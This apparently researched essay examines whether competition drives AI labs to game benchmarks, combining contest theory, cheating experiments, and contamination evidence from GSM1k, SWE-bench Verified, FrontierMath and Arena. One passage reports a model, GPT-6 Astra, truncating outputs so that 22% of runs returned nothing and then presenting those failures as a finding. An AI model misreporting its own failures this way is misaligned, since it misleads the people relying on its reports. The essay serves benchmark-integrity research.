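Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, used software to record how 65 students in Barcelona solved computer mazes. Among students paid a piece rate, 37.5% cheated, compared with 42.4% in a winner-take-all contest, a difference that chance could easily explain. But weaker players cheated more when they had to compete, as in Dutcher and colleagues' experiment.

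If labs respond as the students did, those that think they are behind will game the most. The worked example predicts equal gaming from both labs because both know the size of the lead and have the same costs. The students did not know how good their opponents were, and those who thought themselves weak may have seen lying as their only chance to win.

Small experiments could disagree because researchers designed them differently. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested this by having 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people online to the designs. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is less than half the 0.2 that researchers typically call a small effect.

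Results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Four designs found strong evidence that competition made behavior worse, and one found strong evidence that it made behavior better. Huber and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen design would usually find an effect between 0.48 in the harmful direction and 0.31 in the beneficial direction. Among the half of the designs that other teams rated highest, the average effect was not statistically significant.

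Only 23 of the 45 designs measured cheating or deception; the others measured behavior such as donations to charity. In some designs, bad behavior did not help people win. The small average is therefore a poor estimate of what happens when cheating leads directly to a prize, but it is a good reason not to rely on the large difference that Dutcher and colleagues found.

### From students to companies

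These experiments are reasonable evidence that the payment system can change how much people cheat, but much weaker evidence of how far an AI lab would go. The students competed for a few euros or dollars, usually against strangers, and had almost no chance of getting caught, so their main reason for honesty was probably conscience.

A lab has far more to gain than the students did, but it also has a reputation that lasts from one model to the next. Customers will eventually use the model and may notice that it is worse than its score suggested. Audits and penalties, which the students did not face, could further discourage gaming.

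The students also knew that they were lying. Someone at a lab who would never report a false score might still add 50,000 Ledger-style problems to a training set and see it as ordinary preparation. Experiments on lying could therefore underestimate how readily labs game benchmarks in permitted ways, even if they overestimate fraud.

Another difference is that a company consists of many people whose interests may conflict. *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* (Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006) considers firms whose division managers compete for promotions and bonuses. A manager could raise a division's profits by releasing more pollution than the firm wanted and hiding it. This would improve the manager's chance of promotion, but the firm could face large costs later. In an evenly matched contest, even a small advantage might make the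 hidden pollution worthwhile for the manager.

The same conflict could arise at Alder. A researcher might win a promotion by getting a higher Ledger score than another team, and have a different job by the time customers found that the model was no better at bookkeeping.

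## Why a close race may never settle

In the previous section's examples, two labs could settle on definite amounts of gaming because luck also helped decide the winner. Chen and colleagues studied a leaderboard without luck and proved that a close race can leave the labs with no stable choice of how much to game.

### A game with no luck

In their game, the people who run a benchmark first decide how to test the models. The labs then choose, all at once, how hard to train for that benchmark. Each model has a fixed capability θ, and its score v(θ, e) depends on that capability and on the lab's benchmark-specific effort e. A lab whose model finishes in place r gets a reward R_r and pays the cost of its effort:

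$$\text{payoff} = R_r - c(e)$$

The labs cannot make their models more capable in this game, so all of the effort is gaming. Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. Chen and colleagues also make three assumptions about scores:

- At the same level of effort, a more capable model scores higher.
- Effort never lowers a score, but its returns diminish and the score eventually levels off.
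- A weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach a given score, and this difference does not shrink as the target score rises.

Suppose that without gaming, Alder's model would score 84% on Ledger, Birch's would score 82%, and the model from Cedar, a third invented lab, would score 75%. Each point gained through gaming costs $1 million. First place pays $5 million, second $4 million and third $1 million. If two models tie, the more capable one ranks higher.

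A lab's overtaking cost is the least it must spend on benchmark-specific training to pass the model ranked just above its own. Birch's is just over $2 million, and first place would bring it only $1 million more than second. Cedar would have to spend just over $7 million to gain $3 million. Neither lab has a reason to game the benchmark, and Alder is already first, so nobody does. This is a pure-strategy equilibrium, and in general zero gaming is one whenever every lab below first place has an overtaking cost at least as large as the prize gap above it:

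$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Here e_r is the effort that the lab in place r needs to pass the model above it.

Cedar could also jump straight to first place, but that would cost more than $9 million and bring in $4 million. Under the assumptions, a long jump is never profitable if none of the single steps are. This is because the effort Cedar needs to catch Alder is at least the sum of what Cedar needs to catch Birch and what Birch needs to catch Alder, and the combined effort costs at least as much as the two parts would separately.

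### Why the labs cannot settle on some gaming

Chen and colleagues showed in two steps that there is no equilibrium in which all the labs game the benchmark a little.

First, a weaker model cannot stay above a stronger one. Suppose Birch had gamed its way past Alder and neither lab wanted to change anything. Birch's higher rank would then have to be worth at least the money it spent raising its score from Alder's level to its own. But Alder, with the better model, could make the same increase for no more money, so it would want to do so too. The order in any pure-strategy equilibrium must therefore match the order of capability.

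Second, Cedar will then be last whether or not it games the benchmark, so it spends nothing on gaming. Birch can stay ahead of Cedar without spending anything, so it doesn't spend either, and the same goes for Alder. So no lab games the benchmark in any pure-strategy equilibrium.

If the first prize rises to $9 million, Birch can spend just over $2 million to gain $5 million, so zero gaming is no longer an equilibrium. It was the only possible pure-strategy equilibrium, so the race now has none.

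If the labs took turns responding to each other, Birch might spend $2.25 million to reach 84.25%, and Alder could retake first place by spending $0.5 million. They could continue until the score to beat reached 87%. Birch would then have to spend its whole $5 million gain to take first place, so it would do better to spend nothing. But Alder would then be spending $3 million when it could win for free. Once Alder stopped spending, Birch would be tempted to spend again. Cedar would stay out because even first place would cost it more than it gained.

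The equilibrium disappeared once Birch's overtaking cost alone fell below the prize gap. Chen and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. In introducing this remedy, they blame the instability on small reward gaps, but their theorem points to large gaps between neighboring places. The temptation is greatest near the top if only first place is rewarded, and around tenth place if the first ten are rewarded equally. Rewards that decline gradually produce less temptation everywhere.

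This argument for gradual rewards is incomplete because the game holds capability fixed, so a large prize gap can do no good in it. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a large gap also leads to real improvement.

### How little training it can take

Chen and colleagues estimated how much extra training a model would need to overtake a more capable one. They used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, with size as a stand-in for capability. They trained each one on practice material for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to its scores as training continued. According to the curves, under standard evaluation a model could pass the next largest after about 18 extra training steps of eight examples each, or about 144 examples. That much training would cost almost nothing compared with any prize a lab might care about.

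The curves also fit the assumptions about scores. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training to match the 7-billion-parameter model at 88% accuracy than at 86%.

On another benchmark, HellaSwag, no amount of extra training would let a smaller model catch a larger one, so a lab would have no reason to try. Chen and colleagues argue that competing labs' models are closer in capability than these five were. That is plausible near the top of a leaderboard, but the experiment did not test it. All five models also came from one company, and the researchers assumed that the models had started with about the same preparation. A lab that has already trained heavily for Winogrande would probably gain much less from another 144 examples.

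Many leaderboards combine several tests. For these, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the smallest share of a benchmark's tasks that a lab would have to train on to finish first. The paper treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a task is like bribing a voter. Finding the smallest set of tasks can be computationally very hard, but a lab only needs a set that takes less effort to train on than first place is worth.

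### What happens without a pure-strategy equilibrium

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no competitor gains by changing its own strategy alone. But their proof rules out only pure-strategy equilibria, and only on leaderboards where at least one overtaking cost is below the prize gap. The labs could still have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each lab chooses its spending at random and none can expect to gain by changing its own probabilities.

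Economists have studied this possibility in all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidders win. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) finds a single equilibrium when two bidders know everything about each other, and it is in mixed strategies, meaning that bids are randomized. A lab with a better model resembles a bidder with a head start, a case that *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) analyzes. *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs* (Siegel, 2014) gives a method for finding the equilibrium when there are several prizes.

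With the $9 million first prize, Alder and Birch are in effect bidding for the $5 million gap between first and second place, and Alder starts two points ahead. In the mixed equilibrium, each lab spends nothing 40% of the time. Otherwise, Alder spends up to $3 million and Birch spends between $2 million and $5 million, with every amount in each lab's range equally likely.

Birch cannot improve on this. If it spends b million dollars, for any b between 2 and 5, its chance of passing Alder is b/5. Its expected gain is then b/5 × $5 million, which is exactly what it spent. The results are as follows:

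| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Score without gaming | 84% | 82% |
| Average spending on gaming | $0.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Chance of first place | 58% | 42% |
| Average gain over the second prize, after spending | $2 million | $0 |

If neither lab could game the benchmark, Alder would always win and keep the full $5 million. Here the labs spend an average of $3 million between them, and the weaker model comes first 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is endless fine-tuning, rather than a leaderboard that settles into the wrong order. In this example, the leaderboard would also often be in the wrong order, though not permanently.

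This is a reasonable description as long as rivals cannot predict how much a lab will spend, even if the lab does not choose the amount at random.

### Noise and unknown rivals

Real scores are noisy, and enough noise restores a pure-strategy equilibrium, as in Lazear and Rosen's model. With little noise, a slightly higher score makes a win almost certain, so each lab wants to slightly outscore the other, as Alder and Birch did above.

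The previous section's main example had a $60 million prize gap and 5 points of noise in each lab's score. If the noise were only 2 points, about what Ledger's choice of 400 questions produces, each lab's spending under the formula would be $107 million for an even chance at $60 million. Either lab would do better to spend nothing, so this is not an equilibrium. With the costs in that example, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists at 4 points of noise but not at 3.5.

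Whether a race settles depends partly on how uncertain a lab still is about its score when it stops spending. If Ledger's questions are public, Alder can test its model before release and train it further if the score is too low. Alder has less control over how Arena's visitors vote. A race on a public fixed test may therefore be less likely to settle than the published margin of error suggests.

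Nalebuff and Stiglitz also found in *Prizes and incentives* that contests with little risk have no pure-strategy equilibrium in which equal competitors make the same choice. In their model, effort produces something useful, and with two competitors the mixed equilibrium can come fairly close to the best possible outcome. As more competitors join, the contest becomes more intense until the effort eventually uses up all the benefit. A leaderboard with many labs close together might be similarly wasteful, and more so if much of the effort is gaming.

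Uncertainty about rivals can have the same effect as noise. Birch may not know how good Alder's next model is or how easily Alder can raise its score. The result then looks random to Birch, even if Alder makes a definite choice. In all-pay auctions, such private information can produce a pure-strategy equilibrium. Amann and Leininger (1996) examined how these equilibria relate to the mixed ones that arise when bidders know almost everything about each other. Labs also may not know how many rivals they have. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* extends Lazear and Rosen's model to contests with an unknown number of entrants, such as online coding competitions.

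An equilibrium can include gaming when labs are uncertain about each other. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which results are noisy and competitors know their own ability but not their rivals'. Each competitor divides effort between creative work, which depends on expertise, and routine work, which improves results without expertise. A pure-strategy equilibrium exists, but competition leads less able competitors, though not the most able, to do more routine work than they would alone.

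The researchers also examined nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used a larger number of creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine techniques. This fits the model. But because all the programs came from competitions, they don't show how much routine work the same people would have done without rivals.

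Qiu and colleagues also proved that a steeper prize schedule leads to more creative effort in their model, where a competitor can respond to a larger prize by doing better work. Chen and colleagues argue for gradual rewards, but a lab in their game can only prepare for the test, so the two results need not conflict.

### When labs compete again and again

In Chen and colleagues' analysis, labs choose once and at the same time. Real labs release models in turn, so a lab that loses first place can respond. If first place on Ledger is worth $5 million a year more than second, but Alder can retake it within a month, Birch would gain only about $420,000 from its time at the top, less than the $2 million cost of overtaking Alder. Expecting a quick response could therefore discourage Birch from gaming the benchmark, although gaming could still be worthwhile if customers who arrived during that month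 stayed for years.

Repeated competition could also allow restraint. Alder and Birch might each avoid gaming for as long as the other did, because both would lose money if the race resumed. This would be hard to maintain because neither lab can see the other's training data, so Birch might not be able to tell whether Alder's new score came from real progress or from 50,000 practice problems. A new lab with no stake in the arrangement could also enter at any time.

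### Competing for votes across several skills

Raman and colleagues modeled a gentler contest, in which labs care about how often they beat their rivals and not about their rank. Each lab divides its investment among skills such as coding, mathematics and writing. If θ_ik is lab i's capability in skill k, w_k is the weight on that skill, and N is the number of labs, the lab's payoff is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - \text{cost}_i$$

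The function σ converts a model's lead into its chance of winning a comparison. One possible choice for σ is the formula behind Arena's ratings, under which a model with a small lead wins only slightly more than half the votes.

This game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if returns to investment diminish fast enough compared with how sharply the win rate responds to a lead. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Two labs compete in one skill, each unit of investment adds one unit of capability and costs α, and the chance of winning with a lead of z is

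$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau z}}$$

When the labs are level, a little more investment raises a lab's chance of winning by τ/4 per unit. If τ/4 is greater than α, both labs want to pull ahead. A lab that is behind does best by either giving up or jumping past its rival, so the labs can't settle on a pair of fixed investment levels. As τ increases, the contest becomes more like Chen and colleagues' game, in which the smallest lead wins everything.

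Whether a close race settles may therefore depend on how customers read the leaderboard. If they treat a small lead on Arena as a slight advantage, labs gain customers gradually as their ratings rise, but if they all choose the model listed first, only the top lab benefits. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming labs care about win rate makes an equilibrium easier to obtain.

Labs in this model may also specialize. If one gets more from investing in mathematics and another from investing in writing, each may concentrate on its own strength. Arena's data show some lasting differences of this kind. After adjusting for labs' overall strength and for differences between categories, the researchers found that Cohere did consistently well in creative writing, while Anthropic did consistently worse in English than in other categories. Specialization could make the race less intense between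 labs that care about different categories, but they would still compete for first place overall.

### A more crowded leaderboard

Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organizations on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 to the end of that period, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4, so the gaps did not shrink just because leading labs released more models.

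The researchers then checked whether labs improved most where they had been furthest behind. In 106 cases where one of 12 developers got a new top model, they compared the developer's improvement in each of eight categories with its earlier gap to the best rival. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement, other things being equal.

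Chance could produce some of this pattern. A model with an unluckily low rating looks far behind, and its successor then seems to have improved a lot. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate barely changed. They also split 116,257 Arena votes randomly in half and rated the same models on each half, and found that luck alone produced a coefficient of only about 0.10.

A further test gives little support for reading a positive coefficient as a sign that labs are chasing their rivals. In that test, which separated a lab's own earlier rating from its best rival's, a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. Labs improved most where they had been weak. That could happen without any competition, because a weak skill often has easier improvements left to make.

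Crowding should still increase the temptation to game benchmarks. When models are closer together, passing the next one usually takes less effort, so a smaller prize gap is enough to make gaming worthwhile. Chen and colleagues expect this both on old tests where all the leading models do well and on new ones so hard that they all do badly. But the prize gap may also shrink if customers decide that the leading models are nearly interchangeable, and this could offset the effect of overtaking being easier.

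Raman and colleagues' ratings cannot show how much of the convergence came from gaming. A lab that fixes its model's errors in mathematics and a lab that trains its model to write answers voters like could both gain 20 points. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the leaderboard, such as whether the model also improves on tests the lab could not have prepared for.

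## Evidence that labs train toward the tests

Researchers separate real improvement from test preparation by writing new questions that match the old ones, training every model on the same practice material before comparing them, or checking whether a model has memorized the questions.

### New questions in the style of an old test

Suppose Alder's model scores 81% on Ledger and Birch's scores 80%. The people who run Ledger write 400 new problems of the same kind and keep them secret. On these, Alder scores 74% and Birch 79%. The new problems may be slightly harder, which would lower both scores, so the useful figure is the difference between the two drops:

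$$(81 - 74) - (80 - 79) = 6 \text{ points}$$

With 400 problems in each set, that figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain it. Such studies need long tests, or many models that show the same pattern.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies training data, uses an old test and a new one. The old test is GSM8K, a set of school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For the new test, GSM1k, Scale's annotators wrote about 1,200 problems without help from AI, and the researchers checked that the two sets were about equally hard for people.

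Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and the French lab Mistral's models were among the families that did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the original problems. A high probability is a rough sign that the model had seen the text before. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorization therefore seems to explain part of the inflation, and practice on similar problems could explain some of the rest. Even the models with large drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

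The good results of the leading models don't prove that their training data were clean. Memorizing an answer raises a model's score only on problems it couldn't otherwise solve, and by 2024 the best models could solve nearly all of GSM8K. A harder test would have been more likely to reveal any advantage from memorization.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025), one of several harder tests that groups tried that year, altered 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One set of changes left the original solution method intact, and the other made it fail. On the second set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of that drop probably isn't due to memorization, because a problem that needs a new method may be harder.

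*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran models on new math competitions as soon as the problems came out, which avoided the need to rewrite problems. It compared results on the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 round. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a drop in one model's score from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence, but the pattern held for many models.

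### The same practice for every model

The second approach can detect preparation that involves none of a test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared more than 50 base models that developers had trained before or after November 2023. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

$$\text{score} = h(C) + \theta N + \varepsilon$$

Here C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, h is a curve that relates computing to scores, and N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones that used the same amount of computing. The difference was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and about 17 on GSM8K.

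The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. After that, the newer models had almost no advantage on either test. Much of the lead that Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had over Meta's Llama 2 models also disappeared.

A further experiment suggested that the newer models' advantage came mostly from familiarity with the question format. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which full answer a model assigns the highest probability, and the newer models had no advantage there. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones.

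Giving models equal practice can also hide real differences between them. If Alder's model learned useful bookkeeping from 50,000 practice problems, training Birch's model on the same problems would teach it the same skills. The two would then score alike, even though Alder's was better at bookkeeping when it went on sale. The method shows only how much of a lead extra practice can account for.

In 2025, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before the extra training, different benchmarks often ranked the same models differently. Afterwards, the rankings agreed much more closely, and Chen and colleagues note that a general capability factor explained most of the variation in scores. One would expect this if labs had prepared unevenly for different tests, whether they chose the tests deliberately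 or just used different training data.

The method works only if outsiders can train the model, so most of the evidence about equal practice concerns open-weight models. The best-known contest for first place, however, is mainly between closed models.

### Questions that models remember

Researchers can test what even a closed model has memorized by giving it part of a question and asking for the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a set released after Qwen2.5.

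The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first part of each. This is much stronger evidence of an inflated score than familiarity with the wording alone, because a model that can answer half the problems from incomplete questions has almost certainly seen them before. But many copies of the problems had been on the web for years, and the experiment can't show whether anyone at Alibaba meant to include them in the training data.

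Programming tests allow a similar check. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the written description of a software bug and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 53% on problems from software projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference could come from general knowledge of famous projects, which is useful to a programmer and isn't contamination.

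A model can also pass these checks after training on the test, and a lab could exploit this by rewording the questions to hide contamination. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. It matched GPT-4, a far larger model, on the benchmarks, and the usual searches for copied text did not detect the contamination.

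### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed recent account of contamination concerns a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI helped create and most leading labs used to advertise their models. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Software then runs two groups of tests hidden from the model, one to check that the bug is gone and the other to check that everything else still works.

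Some of those tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as part of OpenAI's work on measuring dangerous autonomy as well as progress. The company thus had some reason to want an accurate test, even if an inaccurate one made its models look better.

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

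They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests that demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests that check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. In another, the original repair fixed three bugs, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one.

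OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, only a few points above the record at the time. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the rest of the benchmark may have faults too.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

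The two flaws made each other worse. When a test accepts only one name for a function, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where an equally capable model that has never seen it will usually fail. Those 31 problems account for about 6 points on a benchmark where the leaders were less than a point apart. OpenAI doesn't give the same count for its rivals' models, so we can't tell from this figure whether contamination changed the leaders' ranking.

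OpenAI then looked for memorized material in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave another model, GPT-5, each problem's description, tests and original repair, and let it question the three models for up to 15 turns. A judging model graded how much new detail each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in its questions.

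All three models had been trained on at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for one problem from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the file and function that another repair had changed and reproduced a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third problem, including the line numbers, from little more than its identification number.

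These are the clearest examples from a long search. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. It doesn't report how often each model recalled a problem from training, or what its score would have been without that recall.

Anthropic held the record on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a reason to discredit a benchmark on which it was behind, but its evidence included its own flagship model, and others have since criticized the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's October reviews found one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not judge four others because too little about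 them was disclosed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built its public part from projects whose licenses might discourage companies from training on the code, and kept other parts private. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. The company also pointed to GDPval, its own collection of tasks from various occupations. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private tasks leak less but cost more, and someone has to decide who gets to see them.

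### FrontierMath and access to the answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Earlier models could solve about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. At about the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms a few weeks later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

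Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more.

In a reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

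A lab can benefit from access to a benchmark's problems without training on them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility that OpenAI used the problems to check a process reward model, a program that grades the steps of another model's reasoning. A lab could also use them to choose between training recipes, as some labs have done with other benchmarks. In both cases, the problems would not be in the training data, so a search for memorized text would find nothing. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either.

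Only OpenAI could check its methods against FrontierMath's solutions, and it also controlled whether Epoch could give other labs the same access. Access matters more in a contest for rank when only one lab has it. If every lab had access, all their scores might rise and their order might stay the same.

The holdout set lets outsiders check for an advantage. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions it had, that would suggest the access had helped. The check isn't very sensitive, though. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on 250 open problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so an unfair advantage of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. OpenAI also has the held-out questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

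Later results give little sign of an advantage. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had announced. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more compute, and the sets of problems also differed. In January 2026, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which it had added later. The model solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and only 5 of the 28 OpenAI had full access to. The held-out problems may have been easier, but if seeing solutions had given the model an advantage, it should have done better on the 28.

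### An instruction to reach first place

All of this evidence comes from scores and models, which don't show what people at a lab were trying to do. A rare exception is a July 2025 Business Insider report about xAI's Grok. It said that Scale AI had asked contractors on its Outlier platform to help Grok climb WebDev Arena, LMArena's leaderboard for building web pages. The project's instructions reportedly gave first place as the goal and named a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model to beat.

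The aim closely fits a rank-order tournament, because the instructions defined the target by a rival's position. A lab that cared only about quality could have asked for better web pages. The aim also fits the prediction that labs behind the leader will work hardest to overtake it, although one project can't show that xAI worked harder at this than other labs did. LMArena's chief executive told Business Insider that collecting such data was a normal part of training a model.

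Wanting first place isn't gaming, however. Contractors who write and correct code for web pages may well teach a model to make better ones, which would make the contest useful to users. The report has no comparison that could show whether Grok got better at the work or, like Meta's special version of Llama 4, mainly at pleasing voters. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, didn't reach first place on WebDev Arena.

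### When benchmark scores and real work disagree

If labs train toward tests, two models with similar test scores might differ widely in ordinary work. Epoch AI has looked for such differences by giving models tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which six models did 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders marked the work by the standards Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

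Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Both made mistakes that a conventional test might miss. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Fable made a chart too crowded to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next versions. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard. This time GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two leaders were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

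OpenAI may have prepared more for the benchmarks in the index, but the same gap could appear if nobody had gamed anything. Training for tests is only one of three reasons Hong and colleagues give for why benchmarks and real work diverge. Benchmark designers also favor tasks that are easy to grade, and they choose the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, without asking how well a person would do. A model that is good at clearly defined problems and poor at open-ended ones will score better on benchmarks than at Epoch, even if its maker didn't train it for the tests.

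The models also have different strengths. Lee split the index by subject for the earlier versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in math, a record at the time, and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Two models with different strengths can have the same total on an index, and a set of tasks that calls for more of one skill will then separate them.

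The models ranked in the opposite order on a different set of work tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 data suppliers, and it has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in November, though it described the model as bad at software engineering. If Astra's lead had come only from benchmark training, it probably wouldn't have come first on a new test of professional work.

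Chance may also account for some of the gap. If a model's scores typically vary by 25 points from one task to another, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of nearly 11. That error is smaller if both models do poorly on the same tasks, but a 17-point gap over a few tasks is still much less certain than one over several hundred questions. Evidence of gaming would require a narrower comparison, such as one showing that a model scores much lower on secret math problems than on a public math test of the same difficulty.

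### Does rank competition explain the inflation?

Models have clearly benefited from exposure to test material, but it is harder to say whether competition between labs is the reason. One way to check, based on tournament theory, is to see whether scores are inflated more when competitors are close, on tests that attract more attention, and for labs that are behind.

None of these studies measures how close a lab's rivals were when it trained its model. The GSM1k results hint that competition matters, because several companies were releasing small open-weight models of almost the same size in 2024, and small differences in GSM8K scores could decide which one looked best. But small models also have more problems that they can solve only from memory, so they would show larger drops even if every lab had the same data.

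The same results seem to support the idea that trailing labs inflate their scores most, since Phi and Mistral models' scores dropped more than the leaders' did. Later evidence fits that idea less well. OpenAI found memorized problems in models from three of the strongest labs, and Alibaba's Qwen models were among the best of their size when researchers found that one could fill in missing text from MATH-500 problems. The students who expected to lose cheated more in some experiments, but the evidence from labs doesn't show as clear a pattern.

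Better-known tests show more contamination. Models had memorized more of SWE-bench Verified than of SWE-bench Pro, and MathArena found contamination in an exam that had been public for a year. But the effects of a test's fame and age are hard to separate. People also copy famous tests onto more websites, so accidental contamination would be worse on the tests that matter most for rank too.

Accidental contamination is especially plausible for SWE-bench Verified. Its problems and solutions come from popular open-source projects, which every major lab has good reason to train on, because knowing things like Django's release notes is useful for programming. This could explain why OpenAI found the same kind of contamination in all three companies' models, even if none of them was trying to raise its score.

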